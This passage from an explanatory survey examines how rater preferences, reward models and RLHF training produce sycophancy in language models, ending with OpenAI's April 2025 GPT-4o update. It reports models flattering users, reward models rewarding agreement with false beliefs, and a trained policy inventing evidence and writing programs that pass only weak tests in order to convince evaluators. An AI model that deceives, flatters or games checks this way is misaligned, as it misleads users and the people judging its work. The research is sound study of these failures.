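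In both experiments, participants rated the sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality, or roughly half a point on a seven-point scale. They also trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. Those who had discussed their own conflict with it considered themselves 25% more in the right and were 10% less willing to repair the relationship.

The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so the higher ratings cannot be due to one group having behaved better in their quarrels. This is stronger evidence of cause than a regression on existing votes. It does not fully establish that the preferred advice was worse, because a quarrel has no established correct answer to check the advice against. In the invented conflicts, a clear majority had judged the narrator to be wrong, but the researchers deliberately asked participants to recall ambiguous ones.

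In these experiments, people reading about someone else's conflict preferred sycophantic answers by 0.64 points, and people discussing their own preferred them by 0.46. This is the reverse of what the author-coupling conjecture might suggest. But the comparison is not a clear test, because the readers were imagining themselves as the narrator and reading one answer is very different from having a conversation.

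### When more sycophancy did not please

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, found a slight preference in the opposite direction. They gave 1,510 people ten decisions each from a set of 30, including estimating a tax bill, investing money and deciding how much of $3 to give to a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. For most decisions they then talked to a chatbot for a few minutes before making a final choice.

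One version of the chatbot behaved like an ordinary commercial assistant. The other had an extra instruction to make participants feel confident about the way they were leaning. On average, 62% of the considerations the ordinary version raised supported the participant's leaning, compared with 77% for the more sycophantic version, which also agreed with participants and flattered them more.

Participants did not know which version they had. They rated the more sycophantic one 0.07 points less useful and 0.03 points less enjoyable on five-point scales. Those who had used it were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to ask for the same chatbot again, a choice that took effect for a small random group. These differences are tiny, and the last could be due to chance. By comparison, participants rated the newer GPT-5.2 about 0.18 points more useful than GPT-4o. The experiment gives no evidence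 that people wanted more sycophancy or that they strongly disliked it.

The result also does not show that participants would have preferred a chatbot with no sycophancy, because the ordinary version already favoured their side and was more sycophantic than about three-quarters of the 102 other models the researchers tested. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that existing models may already be close to the level of sycophancy users like best.

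### Why the results differ

The studies compare sycophancy with different alternatives. People may prefer an answer that takes their side to one that tells them they are wrong, but gain nothing from extra praise when an answer already takes their side. Approval would then rise with agreement up to a point and level off or fall, which would fit both Cheng and colleagues' result and Conlon and Schwardmann's. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compares a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one that presents several perspectives without taking sides. If people only disliked being challenged, they should like the two chatbots about equally.

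That paper also points out that researchers use the word "sycophancy" for quite different behaviours. These include endorsing false claims, approving of someone's conduct in a quarrel, supporting their political views and accepting the way they frame a problem. A person might welcome support in a quarrel but be annoyed by a wrong answer to a factual question, so no single percentage can describe raters' attitude to all of these behaviours.

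The studies also differed in how much participants stood to gain from accurate information. Many of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks paid a bonus for a good decision, and the more sycophantic chatbot gave fewer facts and fewer correct answers. Participants may have rated it lower because it was less informative, and its flattery may have mattered little. In Cheng and colleagues' experiments, nobody lost money by accepting bad advice about a quarrel, and any damage to a relationship would come after participants had given their ratings.

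Averaging over many pairs also dilutes the effect, because most pairs do not require raters to choose between agreement and accuracy. In HH-RLHF, only about 15% of pairs contained exactly one answer that wrongly agreed with the user, so even a strong preference on those pairs would have little influence on the average.

Raters usually supply training data by comparing two answers to the same prompt, but neither Cheng and colleagues nor Conlon and Schwardmann asked people to do this. Someone who sees only a flattering answer may not notice what it leaves out. A correction beside it could make the omission obvious, but could also seem harsh by comparison. The crowdworkers who judged misconceptions did see both answers, and they usually chose the correction when it came with an explanation and the falsehood was easy to recognise.

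## Which features do trained reward models score highly?

Raters modestly favour both truth and agreement, but a reward model trained on their choices may not match either preference exactly. It could exaggerate a weak preference or reward something raters dislike. Researchers can test for this by changing one feature of an answer and measuring how the score changes, ideally while people judge the same answers.

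### Rewriting an answer twice

Two ordinary answers differ in many ways at once, so comparing their scores does not show which difference mattered. Researchers can avoid most of this problem by using a counterfactual pair, which is two versions of one answer that differ, as far as possible, in a single feature. They usually have a language model write the versions.

Researchers can test whether a reward model favors a feature, such as technical language, by having a language model add it to an existing answer and comparing the scores. The language model may also tidy the grammar or drop an unusual phrase, and these changes may affect the score too. *RATE* (2024) therefore uses two rewrites. The language model first makes the answer more technical, then rewrites the technical version to make it plain again. Researchers compare the scores of these two versions and set the original aside. Because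 both versions have been rewritten, the effects of the unrelated changes should largely cancel out.

One way to estimate how jargon affects a reward model's score is to rewrite a plain sentence with jargon, rewrite the result in plain language, and compare the scores of the two rewrites. For example, "Antibiotics won't help, because a virus causes colds" might become a sentence about antibacterial agents lacking efficacy against viral pathogens, and then a plain sentence again.

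Rewriting twice cannot guarantee that only one feature changes. A longer version may gain a useful example, and a vaguer one must lose some detail, so a higher score for one version is hard to interpret unless people also judge the same pair.

### Five features and 500 pairs

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, used this method to test five features, with 100 queries for each: length, list formatting, jargon, sycophancy and vagueness. The queries for length, lists and jargon came from Chatbot Arena. The sycophancy queries expressed an opinion, such as that modern art is lazy. Most vagueness queries were research questions about language technology, where a specific answer is clearly better. Three people judged each pair, and the majority decided.

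The researchers compared these verdicts with the scores of four reward models, all trained on a set of preference pairs released by the developer Skywork. The reward models scored the version with a list higher in 89.5% of pairs and the longer version higher in 60.1%. Across all five features, the models disagreed with the human majority in 39.4% of cases. They disagreed in only about 15% of cases for lists, which people also liked, but in more than 50% for jargon and vagueness.

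Not all of this disagreement is error. In a sample of the training data, when only one answer in a pair used jargon, it was preferred 54.4% of the time. A reward model could match that rate by adding about 0.18 to the score of an answer that uses jargon. Other differences easily outweigh this bonus in an ordinary pair, but almost nothing else differs in a counterfactual pair, so the version with jargon would score higher nearly every time. If three raters each had a 54.4% chance of choosing the version with jargon, a majority would choose it in about 57% of pairs. The reward model would then disagree with the majority in about 43% of pairs, even if it predicted each rater's chances exactly.

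However, noisy votes cannot explain disagreement above 50%, except by luck, because a reward model that always scored the answer most people favour higher would match a majority of three more often than not. The correlations are also hard to attribute to noise, which would pull a correlation toward zero without changing its sign. On a scale from −1 to +1, people's choices had an average correlation of −0.12 with the five features, meaning people leaned slightly against them, while the reward model's choices had a correlation of +0.36.

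Some of the difference could arise because the people in the experiment had different tastes from whoever labelled the training data. This may explain part of the result for jargon, which the training labels slightly favoured. It doesn't explain the result for vagueness well, because vagueness had about the same relation to people's choices in the training data as in the experiment.

Vagueness is the clearest case in which a reward model's score follows neither quality nor approval. The specific answer was better and people tended to prefer it, but the reward models often scored the vague one higher. Bharadwaj and colleagues suggest that vague statements attract fewer penalties in training data because they are harder to prove false. Many of the errors in this experiment seem to come from reward models learning to give surface features too much weight. Using raters who are less easily flattered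 would not necessarily remove these errors.

### Flattery is an exception

The reward models scored the sycophantic version higher about as often as people chose it, or slightly less often. Judged by that overall rate, the models had learned how much people like sycophancy.

The reward models had learned little about when people prefer the sycophantic version. They disagreed with the human majority on 40.6% of the individual pairs. If people choose the sycophantic version about half the time, random scoring would disagree with them on 50%, so the models did only a little better than chance. Noise in the votes may account for some of the disagreement.

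The rewritten answers also praised the user more than they endorsed false beliefs. In the paper's example, the sycophantic version praises a question about the benefits of exercise as insightful. The results therefore concern flattery and provide little evidence about mixed pairs.

Bharadwaj and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet judge the same pairs. The LLM judges favoured the sycophantic version about 75–85% of the time, compared with about 50% for people. A developer who replaced raters with one of these judges could reward flattery much more than the raters would have. All three models date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones may behave differently.

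### Length, doubt and agreement in newer reward models

Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models in *One Bias After Another*, mainly on questions with known answers, so they could measure quality without asking raters. Four of the models were recent and ranked near the top of RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models. The fifth, DeBERTa, was older and smaller, and is named after the language model it was built on.

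To test the effect of length, the researchers compared the scores of wrong and correct solutions to school mathematics problems, both about 170–180 words long. They then had a language model pad the correct solutions to about 480 words and repeated the comparison. Padding made DeBERTa more likely to score the correct solution above the wrong one, but made several of the newer models less likely to do so.

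The newer models' developers had selected training data to remove a preference for long answers, and Fein and colleagues conclude that they overcorrected. The result also differs from voting on Chatbot Arena, where greater length strongly predicted votes for an answer. A correct but padded solution may deserve a lower score than a concise one, but it is still better than a wrong one. On these problems, the length penalty made the scores less accurate without bringing them closer to what ordinary users approve of.

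To test the effect of expressing doubt, the researchers added a phrase such as "I'm not entirely sure" to some answers. A wrong answer does less harm if it admits doubt, so the phrase should raise its score, but all five reward models tended to score it lower. When the phrase appeared in the correct answer, the models' accuracy at picking that answer over a wrong one fell by 22.6% on average. The models may have learned what wins raters' approval, since raters also tend to prefer assertive answers.

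The test of agreement used only questions where a reward model had already scored the correct answer highest. The researchers added a suggested answer to the user's message and checked whether the reward model now scored that answer highest.

| Reward model | Agreed when the user was wrong | Agreed when the user was right |
|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 63% | 60% |
| Skywork, Qwen 0.6B | 43% | 84% |
| Skywork, Qwen 8B | 24% | 96% |
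| AllenAI, Llama 8B | 58% | 99.6% |
| Skywork, Llama 8B | 31% | 89% |

A reward model that scored only correctness would have 0% in the middle column and 100% in the last. None of the five models matched both figures. Lack of knowledge cannot explain this, because each had ranked the correct answer first before the user suggested another. The AllenAI model almost never stopped ranking the correct answer first when the user supported it, but did so on more than half of the questions when the user was wrong.

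The last column also shows that adding text to the prompt can change the scores for reasons unrelated to agreement. Skywork's Llama model stopped favouring the correct answer on 11% of questions even though the user had suggested that answer. Some of the model's agreement with wrong suggestions may also come from this sensitivity to added text.

No raters judged these answers, so the scores could reflect either a preference for agreement that the reward models learned from raters or a simpler tendency to reward answers that repeat words from the prompt.

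Fein and colleagues also found that scores depended on where the correct option appeared in a list, and on whether an answer resembled the writing of particular language models. To measure this resemblance, they calculated how much higher a probability one language model assigned to a text than a panel of others did. The correlation with reward averaged about 0.1 in absolute value, but reached 0.2 to 0.4 for some language models. Raters probably did not set out to reward a particular model's style, but some language models write better answers than others, so part of the correlation could reflect quality.

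Such tests detect only the features that someone thinks to examine. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) points out that most work on bias in reward models either targets one bias at a time or requires researchers to specify the unwanted feature in advance.

### Intended and unintended features

Another approach uses ordinary answers to estimate the weight of many features at once. Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues (2025) did this in *SEAL* for two versions of a reward model from OpenAssistant, an open-source project. Only the later version's training data included HH-RLHF, so comparing the two suggests what the model learned from the crowdworkers' choices in that dataset.

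GPT-4 labelled the dataset's 160,800 pairs for 19 features. Two of them, helpfulness and harmlessness, were the qualities the dataset was meant to teach. The reward model might have picked up the other 17, such as eloquence and positive sentiment, by accident. The researchers then estimated how much each feature raised the reward model's score when the others stayed the same.

The weight on harmlessness rose from −0.85 in the earlier version to 2.09 in the later one, while the weight on eloquence fell from 1.40 to 0.81. Under the Bradley–Terry rule, a response that scores 2.09 higher than another has an 89% chance of being chosen, and one that scores 0.81 higher has a 69% chance. Training on raters' choices moved the reward model toward an intended quality and away from an unintended one, although the weight on eloquence remained substantial. These are correlations in existing text, so the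 weight on eloquence may partly reflect clearer content.

In 26% of pairs, the later version still gave the higher score to the answer raters had rejected, even though it had trained on those pairs. In 8% of all pairs, the earlier version had agreed with the raters and the later one did not. These disagreements are less worrying because many pairs contained nearly equal answers. GPT-4 found no difference in helpfulness or harmlessness between the answers in 73% of pairs.

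When GPT-4 did find a difference, it agreed with the raters on 86% of the pairs where both versions of the reward model had matched their choice, but on only 34% of the pairs where neither version had. Some of the raters' choices in the second group may have been mistakes, which the reward model avoided because it had learned the intended quality better than the raters applied it. But GPT-4 and the reward model could also have learned the same associations from their training text. Revel and colleagues favour the second explanation but could not test it without access to that text. They also found that different language models sometimes gave different labels.

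In a smaller experiment, the researchers had a language model change the style of 1% of the pairs while keeping the meaning. The reward model's agreement with raters fell from 74% to 71%. Among the style changes they measured, only positive tone had a clear effect. When a rejected answer became more positive, the odds that the reward model would switch to favouring it rose by about 12%, though it still switched only occasionally.

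### Scoring every word in the vocabulary

Even a carefully rewritten answer contains many words, any of which might affect its score. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025), Christian, Kirk and colleagues tested one word at a time. They had each of ten open reward models score every item in its vocabulary as a reply to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Each vocabulary had about 128,000 or 256,000 items, including words, parts of words, emoji and fragments of code. Scoring every item can reveal preferences that nobody thought to look for.

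One reward model scored forms of the word "love" highest, while another from the same developer scored forms of "freedom" highest. The first model's lowest-scoring items included slurs and words for violent crimes, while the second's were mostly code.

The researchers compared the scores with published lists that grade words by emotional tone, in one case from −5 to +5. Words with a more positive tone scored higher. The score also rose more steeply from mildly to strongly positive words than from strongly to mildly negative ones, so the scores differed more among good replies than among bad ones.

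When the question asked for the worst thing ever, negative words scored higher. On average, the scores now distinguished more finely among negative words, though only five of the ten models showed this effect. Many items scored badly on both questions, and a few noncommittal replies, such as "depends", scored well on both, so one ranking was not simply the reverse of the other. Christian and colleagues worry that asking raters only which answer is better makes reward models less sensitive to how bad a harmful answer is. The standard loss treats choosing one answer and rejecting the other as the same event, so any such effect would have to come from the raters' attention or from the kinds of answers they compare.

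### How far this measures emotive meaning

Reward models may score "love" highly mainly because it is a sensible answer to the question, not because the word evokes warm feelings. The results for the question about the worst thing support this explanation. If the models favored pleasant words whatever the user asked, those words should have kept some advantage there, but they did not.

There is some evidence that reward models favor pleasant replies in general. Christian and colleagues searched for high-scoring replies of several words and found that the top replies to the "worst thing" question scored lower than the top replies to the "best thing" question. Replies that called the matter subjective also did especially well on the "worst thing" question. The researchers suggest that the reward model gives low scores to negative sentiment even where it is appropriate. But training does not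 determine how scores on different prompts compare, so the lower scores on the "worst thing" question are weak evidence.

To isolate emotive meaning, researchers would need words that describe the same thing but evoke different feelings, like Stevenson's "old maid" and "elderly spinster". The lists of emotional tone do not provide such pairs. "Love" and "murder", for example, differ in what they describe as well as in the feelings they evoke.

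Slurs and neutral names for the same groups both appeared among the lowest-scoring replies, so replacing a slur with a neutral name did not reliably produce a good score. Christian and colleagues suspect that the neutral names appeared mostly in unsafe or rejected answers in the training data. If so, their low scores reflect those answers rather than what the names describe or how most people feel about them.

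A comparison with human rankings supports this suspicion. On the website EloEverything, users vote on which of two things they rank higher. "Black people" came about 200th among more than 7,000 items on the site, but about 6,600th on average in the reward models' rankings. Overall, a reward model and the site's users would put two randomly chosen items in the same order about 65% of the time, while two reward models would agree about 78% of the time. Some disagreement is unsurprising because the site's users are not a representative sample, see pictures, and answer a less specific question, but these differences do not obviously explain such a large gap for one group's name.

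Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. This held for all ten reward models when the question was about the best thing ever, but for only two after the researchers adjusted for common words being more positive. When the question was about the worst thing, it held for eight models even with that adjustment. Christian and colleagues compare this pattern to people's tendency to like what they have often seen. They suggest it comes from the underlying language models, which learned to assign higher probability to common words.

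Single-word replies are unlike the answers that reward models usually score, and small changes in the prompt can greatly affect the results. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) reports that five reward models scored between 0.42 and 0.59 on a test with short replies, and between 0.69 and 0.79 with an instruction that matched the task. A strange ranking of single words may therefore be a poor guide to how a reward model would rank full answers that contain them.

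### Preferences that no rater expressed

The contrast between "love" and "freedom" was part of a wider pattern. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) compared reward models built from two families of language models, Meta's Llama and Google's Gemma. They used 54 versions of the question and a list of words that psychologists had sorted into two groups. "Agency" words, such as "success" and "skills", concern individual goals; "communion" words, such as "family" and "friends", concern relationships.

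Reward models built from Llama ranked agency words higher as replies to positive questions than those built from Gemma did, while the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. The pattern reversed for negative questions. Before any reward training, the underlying language models already differed in the same way in the probabilities they assigned to each word as a reply.

The researchers also treated the difference between two language models as if a reward had produced it. Rearranging the formula for the ideal trained policy shows that the reward that would turn one model π₁ into another model π₂ is

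r(x, y) = (1/β) · log(π₂(y | x) / π₁(y | x)) + a constant for each prompt.

This ratio can be huge for words that neither model would use, so the researchers gave more weight to words to which at least one model gave a high probability. On this measure, the reward that would turn a small Gemma model into a small Llama model was highest for "Freedom" and very low for "Love". "Freedom" scored higher than "Love" in all 21 pairings of Gemma and Llama models they tried.

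To rule out differences in the ratings, the researchers then trained their own reward models from both families with identical data and settings. With about 77,000 preference pairs, the gap between the families narrowed early in training but stopped shrinking about a third of the way through. Largely removing the gap took roughly 100,000 pairs or more from another dataset. Reward models built from Qwen, a third family, still showed a gap after 100,000 pairs. So did two existing reward models trained on more than 630,000 pairs, although their developers had used a method designed to preserve the original model's language abilities.

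Such leanings survive partly because the standard loss adjusts scores only when they mispredict recorded choices. If few raters compared answers that differed in agency and communion, little in the data would correct the reward model's initial leaning. Some of its preferences would then come from the human writing the language model learned from, rather than from raters.

This experiment is stronger evidence of cause than a comparison of finished reward models, because only the starting model changed. But it used only one-word replies. Christian and colleagues did not test whether a Llama-based reward model would score advice about independence higher than advice about family in a full conversation, or whether reward models also inherit a tendency to score flattery highly from their starting models.

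### Are truth and agreement separate inside a reward model?

All the methods so far use a reward model's scores to infer what it has learned. Researchers can also examine its internal representation of an answer, which is a long list of numbers. The final layer multiplies each number by a fixed weight and adds up the results to produce the score.

A reward model represents an answer as a list of numbers, and a feature such as agreement may correspond to a direction, meaning a particular pattern of change across that list. Researchers can find this direction by averaging the representations of many agreeing answers and subtracting the average for many disagreeing ones. If truth and agreement had clearly separate directions, researchers could check how much each contributes to the score.

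Fein and colleagues tried removing such directions, which reduced the biases related to length and expressions of doubt but did not work for agreement. Whenever the change made a reward model favor agreement less when users were wrong, it also made the model favor agreement less when users were right, or caused some other harm. Agreement with the user therefore seems to be mixed up with signals that the reward model needs, which is plausible because agreeing is the correct response to a true claim. However, the test used one simple method of finding directions, and a better method might separate agreement from those signals.

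Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, measured how closely six directions matched the final layer's weights. In one Skywork reward model, the agreement direction matched best, at 0.34 on a scale where 1 is a perfect match. The model gave sycophantic answers lower scores in direct tests, so this match may not mean that it rewards sycophancy, but those tests used only two pairs. The directions for confidence and hedging both matched positively, although they should be near opposites, so the six directions may share something more general than their names suggest.

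Nadaf also found that the parts of the network that contributed most directly to the score were not the ones that changed it most when replaced. A direction that matches the final layer's weights may therefore have little effect on actual scores. This comparison used a single pair of answers per category, but it is a good reason to check any such finding by changing the representation and measuring how the score changes.

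Other researchers use sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal activity into many features that people can try to label. *SteerRM* (2026) uses them to locate features related to formatting in reward models. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a reward model from the features of a Gemma language model and lists some that help it recognise truthful answers on TruthfulQA. One is labelled "WRONG, untrue remarks" and another "Negation or disagreement". Going by these labels, the model has separate features for untruth and disagreement but uses both to judge truth. A disagreement feature could work well on TruthfulQA, where a truthful answer often contradicts a common falsehood, but fail when the user is right.

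Two studies of language models are more detailed, though neither examined reward models. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) found separate directions in the models' activations for agreeing with a false claim, agreeing with a true one and praising the user. The researchers could strengthen or weaken each behaviour without much effect on the others. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) examined twelve open models and found that they detected the user's error even when they agreed with it, and that the same components drove both the detection and the agreement.

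The two findings are compatible, because the same components can produce several distinct directions. If reward models inherit this structure from the language models they are trained from, they may represent both that a claim is false and that an answer agrees with the claim. Their scores would then depend on how training weighted the two signals. That would fit the behavior of the reward models that ranked the right answer first until a user suggested a wrong one.

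However, the weighting may not involve just two distinct signals. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open reward models and found that all were vulnerable to reward hacking. Removing a whole group of internal directions worked better than removing only those related to style, which suggests that several directions together produce the errors. To test truth and agreement directly, researchers would need answers that agree and disagree with both true and false claims. They could then change each signal separately inside the reward model and measure how the score changes.

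## What do language models learn when trained against these rewards?

A reward model that favours agreement affects users only when developers train a policy against its scores or use them to pick answers. Either can turn a small difference in score into a large difference in how often users hear that they are right.

### How training amplifies a preference

Shapira and colleagues analysed this step for the ideal trained policy, which reweights each of the starting model's answers by e^(βr). Let A be 1 for an answer that agrees with the user's false belief and 0 for an answer that corrects it. On a given prompt, training changes the share of agreeing answers by

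change in agreement = Cov(A, e^(βr)) / E[e^(βr)].

The covariance and the average E are both taken over the starting model's answers. If agreeing answers have larger weights e^(βr), on average, than correcting ones, the covariance is positive and training increases agreement. If the covariance is negative, training reduces agreement.

Suppose 20% of the starting model's answers agree that antibiotics will cure a cold, and every agreeing answer scores 1 while every correction scores 0. Each correction then has a weight of 1, and at β = 1 each agreeing answer has a weight of about 2.72. The covariance is 0.2 × 0.8 × (2.72 − 1), or about 0.275, and the average weight is 0.2 × 2.72 + 0.8 × 1, or about 1.34. Dividing the covariance by the average weight gives a rise of about 20 percentage points, so the trained policy agrees about 40% of the time. At β = 2, the same reward model, trained on the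 same data, produces a policy that agrees about 65% of the time.

Smaller advantages can also have a large effect when β is high. A net lead of 0.24, which corresponds to a six-point effect on raters' choices, would raise agreement from 20% to 24% at β = 1 and to 45% at β = 5.

The starting model matters too, because training can only reweight answers the model already gives. If it agrees with the user in 1% of its answers, a 1-point reward advantage for agreeing raises that share to 2.7% at β = 1 and 6.9% at β = 2. Shapira and colleagues conclude that amplification almost disappears when the starting model is confident of the facts whatever the user believes. This is true under moderate pressure, but at β = 5 the same 1% would become 60%.

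A reward model has a reward tilt on a prompt if it gives agreeing answers a higher average score than correcting ones. When β is small, training favours whichever kind of answer has the higher average score. As β grows, the highest-scoring answers count for more and can reverse the direction of change. Suppose a model agrees 20% of the time before training. Every correction scores 1, while 95% of agreeing answers score 0 and the other 5% are so charming that they score 3. Corrections have the higher average score, and training at β = 1 lowers agreement from 20% to 15%. Training at β = 2 instead raises it from 20% to 42%, and nearly all the agreeing answers are then the charming kind.

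Best-of-N follows a similar rule:

change in agreement = N · Cov(A, U^(N−1)),

where U is the share of the starting model's answers that score no higher than the answer in question. Only the order of the scores matters here. If every agreeing answer outranks every correction, best-of-4 raises agreement from 20% to 59%, even if the lead is only a hundredth of a point. A lead that small would barely affect a policy trained at β = 1.

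### Why mixed pairs decide the tilt

Only mixed pairs, which set an agreeing answer against a correction, show how agreement compares with correction. Comparing two agreeing answers can show only which of them is better. Shapira and colleagues prove that, if ratings are unlimited and choices fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly, the tilt on a prompt equals the average log-odds, across mixed pairs, that the agreeing answer beats the correction. If every agreeing answer beats every correction 73% of the time, the tilt is 1, as in the example above.

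Because the tilt averages log-odds, it can be negative even when agreeing answers win most comparisons with corrections. Suppose 90% of agreeing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the other 10% are so blatant that they win only 1% of the time. Agreeing answers then win 54% of mixed pairs overall, but the average log-odds are about −0.09 because the lopsided losses, though few, outweigh the narrow wins.

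Real choices rarely fit the Bradley–Terry rule exactly. The result still holds if raters' lean towards agreement is large compared with the reward model's errors in predicting their choices. For example, if all the relevant probabilities lie between 10% and 90% and the average error is two percentage points, the reward model is guaranteed to lean towards agreement when raters' lean exceeds about 0.22 in log-odds, or roughly 55 to 45 for a single pair. Below such a threshold there is no guarantee, and Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four answers in which raters lean towards agreement but the best-fitting reward model leans slightly the other way.

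This kind of tilt is towards whatever the user believes, so raters could favour answers that support the user's view even when two users hold opposite views on the same question. Collecting prompts from both sides would therefore not cancel it.

The claim that only mixed pairs matter applies to a reward model that can fit each prompt separately. Real reward models use the same parameters for all prompts, so what they learn from one kind of pair affects their scores on another. In the earlier two-weight example without mixed pairs, a reward model could fit the ratings perfectly by scoring agreement alone. It would then have a tilt of 3 on the first mixed pair it scored, even though no rater had compared such a pair.

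### Tilt in public reward models

To see how common tilt is in practice, Shapira and colleagues used factual questions in which the user pressures the model, either by suggesting an answer or by challenging the model's first answer and asking whether it is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 answers under instructions to support the user and 64 under instructions to put accuracy first. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with about 0.4, 3 and 7 billion parameters, scored all the answers.

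The agreeing answers had a higher average score than the corrections on roughly 30–40% of prompts. This share was similar for all three reward models, so the largest was no better than the smallest. The share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer.

The researchers then divided the prompts by the direction of the tilt and applied best-of-N to answers from a different language model. A larger N made the selected answer more likely to be sycophantic on prompts where the tilt favoured agreement, and less likely on the others. The same reward model can therefore increase sycophancy on one question and reduce it on another. This may partly explain why, in the experiments by Sharma and colleagues, selecting answers with Claude 2's reward model reduced some kinds of sycophancy while training increased others.

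The best-of-N result supports the predicted link between scores and behaviour, but it is not independent evidence that raters caused the tilt, because the same reward model both defined the tilt and selected the answers. Shapira and colleagues also compared a public model before and after reinforcement learning and found more sycophancy afterwards. This comparison is weaker because the model's developers may not have trained it against any of the three reward models in the study.

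The 30–40% figure may partly reflect tone, because answers written to support someone are probably warmer and less hedged than answers written to be accurate, and the researchers did not control for length or sentiment. A few prompts are also poor tests of truth, because a reward model can favour agreement on them without making a mistake. One asks "What is your favorite color?" and has the user suggest blue, and one of the listed templates has the user suggest the correct answer.

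### Gaining score while losing approval

If raters favour agreement, training can amplify it even when the reward model makes no errors. Reward models do make errors, and a language model can exploit them until even raters would like its answers less.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) is the classic measurement of what happens when language models are trained against a reward model. Human ratings were too expensive, so the researchers used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human raters. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers and trained smaller reward models on most of those labels. They then optimised language models against the small reward models and scored the results with the large one. As optimisation continued, the large model's score rose and then fell, while the small models' scores kept rising.

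For best-of-N, a simple curve described the large model's score:

score = d(a − b·d),

where d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting model, and a and b depend on the small reward model. The score peaks at d = a/(2b) and is back where it started at d = a/b. The researchers chose this formula from results with N up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted results with N up to 60,000.

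Random error alone would not produce such a fall. If a small model's score were the large model's score plus independent, normally distributed noise, choosing high-scoring answers would still raise the large model's score, but by less than expected. The policies must have found answers that the small models systematically overrated. This fits the possibility, raised earlier, that a reward model learns surface features that merely accompany approval.

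The large model had learned from the choices of InstructGPT's raters, so its falling score shows that predicted approval fell. The experiment did not measure quality. Gao and colleagues found that more comparisons and larger reward models generally improved the results and reduced over-optimisation. But if raters favour answers that agree with them, more of their ratings will only teach the reward model that preference more precisely.

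Gao and colleagues found that a penalty for moving away from the starting model had about the same effect as stopping training early, but they warned that this result might depend on their settings. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) notes that researchers have found the same rise and fall when they train a policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model.

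### More convincing without being more correct

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) used real people to test whether approval and quality diverge during training. They chose two tasks with known answers. In one, a language model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it and argued for its choice. In the other, the model wrote a program.

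For the reading task, one reward model had learned from Chatbot Arena votes and another from people's judgements of arguments about such questions. The programming task had no learned reward model. The researchers noticed that people checked programs by writing two or three simple tests, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests available. This reward had a correlation of 0.59 with raters' verdicts, almost as high as the 0.63 between one rater's verdicts and another's. The correlation between true correctness and raters' verdicts was lower, at 0.49.

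Thirty-five experienced readers and ten programming students then judged answers from before and after training, without knowing which were which. The readers had three minutes and could consult the passage, while the programmers had ten minutes and could run the code. Both groups earned more for correct judgments.

| Task and reward | Change in approval | Wrong verdicts, before and after | Wrong answers that people accepted, before and after |
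|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Reading, judgements of arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments. The last column covers only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training, so easier questions cannot explain the increase. People did not try less hard either. The programming students spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs and wrote slightly more tests.

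After training, the policy argued more consistently for wrong answers and invented more believable evidence. In one case it made up a quotation full of economic statistics, and a reader cited them as a reason to agree. Its wrong programs were harder to read but more likely to pass the simple tests people wrote. One passed 27% of the full set of tests, compared with 58% for the program the policy wrote before training, yet it passed every test its evaluator tried.

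Flattery played no part in this. People were trying to judge correctness, and the arguments changed what they believed.

Wen and colleagues presented this as a result of ordinary RLHF. Other researchers later examined the code and found two problems with the reading task. The program cut each passage so short that, in about 86–88% of cases, the policy had too little information to work out the answer. The reward models did not receive the passage at all, so they could score an argument on its plausibility but had almost no basis for judging whether it was true. When the critics re-ran the original set-up, the trained policy answered about 98% of questions with the same letter, A or B.

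The critics then gave the full passage to both the policy and a general reward model. They also switched from Llama 2 to the newer Llama 3.1 and had the policy reason before answering. Training now raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again and kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance but no longer fell as the reward rose. They did not repeat the human study or retrain policies with the other two rewards. In the programming task, the code had cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, but the critics doubted that this explained most of the result there.

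The original team replied that it had left out the passage deliberately. It argued that real raters with little time cannot check a long passage either, so a reward model without the passage imitates realistic supervision. The team also stressed that it had never instructed the policy to deceive anyone or directly rewarded deception.

The reply defends the experiment as a model of weak supervision, but the people in the study had the passage, so the reward models had less information than the raters they stood in for. The human results still show that a policy can become better at convincing careful people of false answers, but not that ordinary training usually has this effect. The critics' re-run suggests that a policy will learn to answer correctly when it is able to and the reward model can recognise correct answers. One of Wen and colleagues' own checks also suggests this. Policies trained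 on true correctness became more accurate, and their remaining errors misled people far less often.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) also reports higher satisfaction alongside less regard for truth. After RLHF, more than 80% of a model's answers received the top satisfaction rating, a 48% increase. In a marketplace scenario, the model also used more empty rhetoric, vague qualifiers, unverified claims and literally true but misleading statements.

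### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known case of sycophancy in a public product began on April 24, 2025, when OpenAI started releasing an update to GPT‑4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger, urged them to act on impulse and reinforced negative emotions.

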